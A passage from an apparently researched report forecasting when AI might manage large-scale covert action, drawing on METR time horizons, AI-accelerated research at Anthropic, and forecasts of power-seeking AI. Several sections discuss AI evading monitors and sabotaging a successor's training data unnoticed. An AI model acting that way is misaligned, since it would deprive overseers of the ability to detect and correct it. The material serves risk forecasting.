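| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
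| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

A system with an impressive 50% horizon could therefore be dependable only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is about two years if horizons double every four months and three and a half years if they double every seven. On this model, AI would reach a 99% success rate on month-long software tasks around spring 2029 if the faster trend holds, and around autumn 2031 if the slower one does.

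Ord's model fits the published 80% horizons only roughly. It predicts that an AI's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Ord's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Both ratios suggest that reliability falls off faster than Ord's model implies. However, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fits in March 2026. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the figures METR reported that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36.

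These comparisons don't show which curve is right, because the 80% figures come from METR's logistic curve rather than a separate count. Ord found that the two curves fitted the data about equally well, and preferred his because it is simpler. For a 16-hour horizon, extending the logistic curve to 99% success gives about 3 minutes with GPT-5's ratio and about 34 minutes with the corrected ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord's 14 minutes is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

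Human success declines more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would predict. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, although mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern. AI agents have also become better at recovering. In samples of failed runs examined by Kwa and colleagues, repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of 32 for the later model o1. If recovery keeps improving, AI agents could manage long tasks sooner than a constant failure rate suggests.

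Reliability matters more for covert action than for most work because one noticed mistake can end the operation, as in the 500-action example described earlier. If every failure is noticed and Ord's model holds, an agent with a 16-hour half-life would have less than a 0.1% chance of completing a 167-hour operation, and one with a 40-hour half-life would have about a 6% chance. A 90% chance would require a half-life of about 1,100 hours.

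This calculation probably overstates the difficulty of covert action in one respect. Many failures on software tasks would never expose anything, since code that does not run is common. But an action can also achieve its purpose and still leave a suspicious trace. Estimating the risk of exposure requires the rate of noticeable mistakes, which METR's tasks do not measure.

Failures are also less random than a half-life implies. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours may therefore be highly reliable at some 16-hour tasks. If it could identify those tasks, it could build a plan from them, and its average success rate would understate the danger.

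### Statistical criticism of the trend

The most detailed statistical critique, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, appeared in October. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In their simpler model, the log-odds of success are:

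ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *α* is the ability of the AI system, *β* is the same for every system, and *f* is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's assumption amounts to assuming *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people several times longer is hardly any more difficult for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two look identical on METR's chart.

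Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on tasks held back from fitting better than the METR-style baseline did, on all 12 scores they used. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The critique matters most to forecasters for tasks longer than any in the data. The 228 tasks stop at 30 hours, and *f* may not stay straight after that. It could flatten if a system that can keep a project on course for a week can also do so for six months. A small gain in ability would then take the horizon from weeks to years. If *f* instead becomes steeper, perhaps because long projects depend on judgement that short ones never test, the horizon could stall while ability kept improving. Extrapolations to 167 or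 2,000 hours assume that neither happens.

Errors in the human timings are a less serious problem. METR treats each task's length as exact, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date of a one-month horizon by about five months if horizons double every four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

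Another objection is that AI companies train their models on the same kinds of task that METR uses. The blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in the range of lengths that then determined the leading models' horizons. Most were machine-learning problems or "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player hacks a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A company that bought more training examples of these could raise its model's horizon without making it much better at anything else. Companies have commercial reasons to train on such tasks, so shash42 does not accuse them of doing it to improve their scores. The later suites make the horizons less dependent on a few tasks, but do not reduce the overlap with what companies train for.

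### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number for each model. This is difficult because models have rarely all been tested on the same benchmarks. Today's hardest benchmarks have not been run on old models, and running the easy ones on today's models reveals little.

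Like Nguyen and Fithian's models, the index uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who sat different exams. In a typical model of this kind, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The method estimates all these numbers together. If model Y beats model X on an old benchmark, and model Z beats Y on a new one, the method can place X and Z on the same scale even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. Researchers can also add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the index is less likely to hit a ceiling like the one at 16 hours.

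Nguyen and Fithian observe that an index score is harder to interpret than a time horizon. A 16-hour horizon describes a kind of task, but an index score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. The index is therefore good for detecting changes in the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before. This finding cannot be turned into a date for covert capability, because nobody knows what score that capability requires.

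The choice between the two measures may matter less than it appears. When Nguyen and Fithian converted their estimates of each system's ability to METR's scale, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. Their own corrected horizons matched less closely. They suggest that METR's chart may in effect measure general ability on its tasks. If so, the chart's steady rise is good evidence that models are improving quickly, but weaker evidence of how many hours of human work they can replace.

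A high score on the index also does not mean that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### From software tasks to hidden operations

METR's earlier tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues note that real work often also involves other agents, limited resources, changing surroundings and a need for high reliability. A large covert operation would involve all of these, as well as opponents. Only a few of the earlier tasks involved an opponent, and those asked the model to write code that could withstand one. They did not test whether a model could work for months among people who might be looking for it.

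Some evidence indicates how much such differences matter. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and seemed to struggle most when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. METR has also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

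The November update tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

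Training may explain part of this gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result at once, as with code and mathematics, and is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Much of covert action is hard to score. For example, a system that alters a set of training data might not learn for a year whether anyone noticed. But whether an automated monitor flags an action is clear immediately, so a model could become good at avoiding monitors while remaining poor at predicting what a suspicious engineer will do.

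How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the codebase. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A time horizon is therefore closer to the work a newcomer could do in that time than to the work an insider could do. An AI trying to hide its actions inside a company would be competing with insiders, who know which requests are normal and whom to ask about an odd one. It could narrow the gap by reading the company's messages and code much faster than any new employee.

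Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on the messier and less messy halves of their tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and reports similar exponential trends from very different starting points. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But the method does not work everywhere. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the time a task takes people was a poor guide to AI success in METR's study of video understanding, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of work tasks.

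If the skills needed for covert action improve at the same rate as software skills, even a large gap means a delay of only a few years. A time horizon one-tenth as long as the software horizon is 3.3 doublings behind, which is 13 months if horizons double every four months and 23 months if they double every seven. A horizon one-hundredth as long is between two and four years behind. But the assumption of equal rates may fail for covert action, because the ability it requires rises as oversight improves, while the difficulty of a week-long programming problem stays the same.

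## What if AI speeds up AI research?

The dates extrapolated in the previous section assume that AI keeps improving at a fixed rate. But AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. If their help speeds up progress, better models arrive sooner and take over more of the research, which speeds up progress further. Researchers call a strong version of this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. It could make AI capable of large-scale covert action years earlier than a fixed trend would. In November 2026, METR reported evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

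### How the loop works

AI companies improve their models by using more computing power (compute) and by improving their software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that turn compute into capability. Most software research is experimental. A researcher thinks of a change, writes code to test it, trains a small model and uses the results to choose the next experiment. AI agents can already do much of the coding, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct agents and review their code instead of writing it themselves. Choosing which experiments to run, a skill forecasters call research taste, is harder to automate.

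Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software quality takes *k* times as much research as the last. Usually *k* is above 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality might also double the research labour. If compute for experiments doubles as well, the company does research twice as fast, and each doubling takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates if *k* is below 2.

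Scarce compute makes acceleration harder. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, doubling labour multiplies research output by only √2, or about 1.4. Progress then accelerates only if *k* is below about 1.4. The table uses invented values of *k* and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Who does the research | *k* | Compute for experiments | Time for six doublings |
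|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff of fixed size | 1.4 | Fixed | 8 years 2 months |
| AI | 1.4 | Doubles each time | 1 year 6 months |
| AI | 1.4 | Fixed | 2 years 11 months |
| AI | 1.7 | Fixed | 5 years |

The first row is too pessimistic about the past, because companies have offset diminishing returns by hiring more people and buying more chips. The other rows assume complete automation, which is too optimistic for today. If AI makes 80% of a project's work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes only 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times faster. The remaining human tasks limit the gain until AI can do them too, at which point progress could jump.

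### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Direct evidence about the loop is scarce because most of it is held inside AI companies. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

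METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After also considering evidence besides the index, METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

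The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. At the time of the assessment, AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, but researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

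Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore rely on METR's judgement as well as its data. METR discloses that Anthropic had offered a job to someone on the team, who turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

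Many researchers had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

METR's estimate is close to a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model meets it under two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

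In August Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. By early November Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

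Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends partly on how much of the acceleration must come from AI. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). That falls short of the threshold on a strict reading that counts only AI's contribution, though on a looser reading an overall doubling that AI mostly explains would be enough.

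### How much faster must researchers be working?

Doubling the rate of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra works this out in three steps.

Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by software quality, so their growth rates add. If each normally supplies half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

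She then asks how much extra labour that would take. A Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, represents output as the product of its inputs, each raised to a power:

*R* = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

*R* is the rate of software progress, *L* is research labour, *C* is compute for experiments and *a* is the importance of labour. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight, so *a* is 0.5. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times.

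Finally, Cotra allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. A tenfold uplift means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers because people in a large team have to coordinate.

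The result of the second step depends heavily on METR's estimate. The next table repeats the step for four estimates of overall acceleration, with 80% of each attributed to AI and software assumed to supply half of progress normally. It omits the later allowance for diminishing returns.

| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI | Software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 times as fast | 2.2 times |
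| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 times as fast | 6.0 times |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 4.2 times as fast | 17.6 times |

METR's plausible range for the acceleration therefore corresponds to anything from useful tools to a transformation of research. The uplift required also depends on *a*, the weight given to labour. Greenblatt's version of the model sets *a* at 0.55, which lowers Cotra's range from 4–9 times to 3.5–7.4 times. If *a* were 0.3, the same software progress would need an uplift of 10–39 times.

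Her assumption about experiment compute may be the weakest. Companies have an obvious reason to give more compute to researchers who can test more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have increased its research compute in proportion to the uplift. In a Cobb-Douglas model, doubling both labour and compute doubles output, so software progress 2.4 times as fast would then need 2.4 times the labour rather than six. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this would cut AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR is confident about training compute, but experiment compute could still have grown, because a company can run many more experiments without training its main models on more chips.

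A Cobb-Douglas model also assumes that enough labour can always make up for limited compute. But some ideas may need an experiment of a certain size, however clever the researcher. A stricter model uses the harmonic mean of the two inputs. In that model, if compute is fixed, even unlimited labour can at most double the rate of software progress. If software progress really has sped up 2.4 times, either this model is too strict or Anthropic has also increased the compute it uses for experiments.

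### Why self-reported uplift is unreliable

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff have informally reported from internal models. This agreement gives her calculation little support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

METR has run controlled trials of whether AI tools speed up software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. The data came from February to June 2025, so the result does not apply to current agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably gained less from AI than those who refused.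 Recruiting developers who will work without AI becomes harder as AI becomes more useful. The second trial also could not accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the report in May 2026 and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as negative ones, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated responses. METR still agreed that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but it relied on other evidence, so its objection to self-reports is not simply an argument for slower progress.

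High self-reports have also failed to match the pace of progress before. A thread quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong discusses a survey of heavy AI users in which the median reported uplift was 2 and the mean was above 3. Taken at face value, those figures would have meant that even the most aggressive published scenarios had underestimated progress. The thread suggests that the answers were probably inflated. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a claimed fourfold productivity gain. It proposed the stricter question of whether the company would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but could do four hours of work in every hour.

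The amount of code engineers produce is easier to measure than how much AI helps them, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated their productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase would still imply a total researcher uplift of more than 2x under standard economic models. His result holds only if each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. An uplift of 2x would be far below what Anthropic's staff report.

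### How the AI Futures Model turns acceleration into dates

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, simulates the feedback loop over time. It tracks effective compute, which Cotra also uses and which is training compute multiplied by software quality. Forecasters first estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The model then calculates how AI labour speeds up research as systems approach and pass that level. Many parameters are uncertain, so the forecasters give each a range of values and run many simulations to produce a distribution of dates.

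The original model used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change shows how much a forecast can depend on the requirement the forecaster chooses.

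By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons as the main basis for its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added methods based on company revenue and on coding uplift, and came to prefer the uplift method. It extrapolates the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. For example, if coders worked 1.5 times as fast today and the excess doubled every six months, they would work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year. The new methods made the group's forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029.

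METR's assessment then moved them much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated on 10 November that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least that size by November. The group responded with several new methods:

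| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertain parameters |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index, using self-reports | December 2027 |
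| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year earlier | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-driven takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives the earliest date because it includes further automation, which most of the simple extrapolations leave out. Its simulations also usually start with AI that has the research taste of a median human researcher. The date moves later when the group also requires the simulations to show AI speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026. A simulation that reached 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November has less momentum than most of those selected to match the November figure alone. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements can sustain takeoff without more hardware, so its date depends on one of the main points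 in dispute.

All the forecasters named on the November update concluded that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

The methods agree partly because they share evidence. Most of them rely on measurements of Anthropic, reports from its staff or METR's assessment, so an error there would move several dates. The low probability that the earlier model gave to the acceleration can also be a reason to doubt the evidence for it. Someone who had fully accepted Kokotajlo's 4%, and who thought METR's findings ten times as likely with the acceleration as without it, would now give the acceleration only about a 29% chance. Few people should trust the earlier model that much, but a forecaster who discards it should hesitate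 to take an exact date from a filtered version of the same model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the model's error and reached no strong conclusions.

### Other readings of the benchmark trend

Another possible explanation for the timing of the acceleration is that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of posts, that progress at the frontier had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024. That speedup came almost entirely from OpenAI and coincided with reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it once did.

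This reading fits the lower estimate of 1.4, since including OpenAI's earlier acceleration makes progress before October 2025 look faster. Epoch AI also linked the acceleration it found in several measures to the reasoning models of 2024, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's guess that AI now causes 80% of the acceleration counts against this reading, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Later models could help decide between the explanations, because a delayed change in training should steepen the trend line once, while a feedback loop should keep steepening it.

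Another possibility is that the trend contains a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview may have scored so well because Anthropic used more training compute than its usual trend predicts. In that case, progress could slow again once compute returned to trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fitted well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. A jump alone fits less well. Mowshowitz says the public models could support that explanation, but Anthropic's more recent internal models do not.

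These refits still show some acceleration, but its size and starting date are less certain. The most recent models matter most for a forecast, and there are only a few of them. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy to measure much further improvement.

### Why a speed-up might not compound

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, progress could stay at the new pace. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year, requires each improvement in AI to speed up research further, by enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

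*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is meaningful evidence from people who saw inside Anthropic, although the company redacted their analysis of particular bottlenecks. The finding covers only a year, however, and some of the inputs behind recent progress may be hard to keep increasing. dprkay estimates from a chart published by OpenAI that spending on AI by the company's researchers who use it most doubled in about five weeks of the summer, to $7,500 a day at list prices. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, it could double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable. Reinforcement learning may already take up so much of training compute that its share cannot double again.

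If Tadepalli is right that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the company could not repeat the gain just by building a better model. It would need to get more chips or take them from other uses. Manufacturing and installing chips takes much longer than copying software. Companies could respond by running smaller experiments or finding ways to learn more from each one, and AI might be good at that research.

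The loop could also work for AI research but stall in other fields. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats that step as one more stage of AI research, so faster research brings TED-AI closer. People who expect a longer wait often think progress is limited by data from other fields. A research model can run thousands of experiments on code, but it can't run thousands of company mergers to learn how executives negotiate. METR studied progress in automating AI research, so its findings don't show how quickly skill would spread to such tasks.

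### What SAR would mean for covert capability

Tadepalli's objection also applies to covert action, because much of it is hard to practise and score. Reaching SAR would therefore not prove that AI was capable of large-scale covert action in the wider world.

Inside an AI company, the gap would be much smaller. To replace the research staff, a system would have to know how to train, test and monitor models and curate their data. It would then know which changes to a training set reviewers were likely to miss, and might have written the software that checks for them. It would still need to hide its plans and avoid careless mistakes, neither of which SAR requires. But sabotaging a successor's training would involve fewer unfamiliar people and problems than an operation spread across many organisations. This narrower covert capability could plausibly arrive around the same time as SAR, or somewhat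 before it.

The company could also use its AI researchers to improve monitoring. How much this helped would depend on whether it trusted their work and gave safety research enough compute. Anthropic and METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

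Faster progress would leave overseers less time, even if their methods stayed equally good. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. If progress doubled in speed, models would advance as much in eleven weeks as they would in five months at the old speed. If it became ten times as fast, they would advance by about two years' worth. Anthropic overlooked the unauthorised access of January 2026 for seven months, which at ten times the old speed would amount to nearly six years' worth of progress.

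## What do surveys and expert judgement predict?

Measurements of software skill and research speed are not enough to predict when AI will be capable of covert action. Forecasters must also make judgements about skills that nobody has measured, such as how soon an AI that is good at programming would become good at deception. Researchers have collected judgements about advanced AI from several thousand people, including AI scientists and people with unusually good forecasting records. The predicted dates range from 2026 into the next century, and much of the spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded.

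### Carlsmith's premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, comes closest to forecasting covert capability. Its forecast concerns AI systems with three properties, one of which is advanced capability. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Several smaller systems can count together, but they must be able to automate the tasks almost completely.

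Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does this, but a thermostat does not. Strategic awareness means that the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

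Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system. The definition does not mention concealment, but a system that hacks or persuades better than any human, and understands how people would react to what it does, would have much of what concealment requires. Carlsmith deliberately set the first condition low enough to include some systems that would not threaten anyone, so an APS system could still be incapable of large-scale covert action.

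Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that, if so, there would be strong incentives to build them. The chance of both is therefore 52%. His other four premises deal with what the systems would do and whether people could correct them, so they depend heavily on propensity. Multiplying all six probabilities gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022.

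Twelve reviewers of the report estimated the probability of the first premise at between 10% and more than 99%, with a median of 70%. Eleven of them also estimated the probability of the incentives premise, with a median of 80%. Multiplying each reviewer's two estimates gives a range from 8% to 69%. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave the first premise 65%, as Carlsmith did. He is now among the AI Futures Project forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027.

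In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters, asked them about the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) describes the procedure. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and could change their answers one last time in May. Good Judgment took the median of the final answers to each question.

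| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% |
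| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought catastrophe was less likely than Carlsmith did, but they thought the systems were more likely to exist. Multiplying their first two answers gives 72%, compared with 52% for his. People often cite superforecasters as sceptics about AI risk, and in this exercise their scepticism was about what happens after capable systems arrive.

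However, the superforecasters' answers do not fit together well. The same project put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at only 40%, half the figure for APS systems. An APS system needs to beat the best humans at only some tasks, so it could well come first, but Carlsmith questions whether the different definitions justify so large a gap. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is also about five times the figure obtained by multiplying their six separate answers together.

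The premise about incentives looks much more likely to be true now than it did in 2021. Carlsmith doubted it partly because he thought that tasks such as translation need no planning, so businesses might prefer specialised tools. Companies now sell AI agents largely because they can plan and carry out work. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the first premise, and we can infer very little about the next five years from a probability for 2070.

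### Surveys of AI researchers

People most often cite the surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, for particular dates. AI Impacts invites people who have published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives a median date for HLMI of 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

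Those dates are not the answer of the middle respondent. AI Impacts asks some people for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, and others for the year by which the chance reaches a given percentage. Each person answers for three points, to which AI Impacts fits a smooth curve. It then averages the curves of all *N* respondents:

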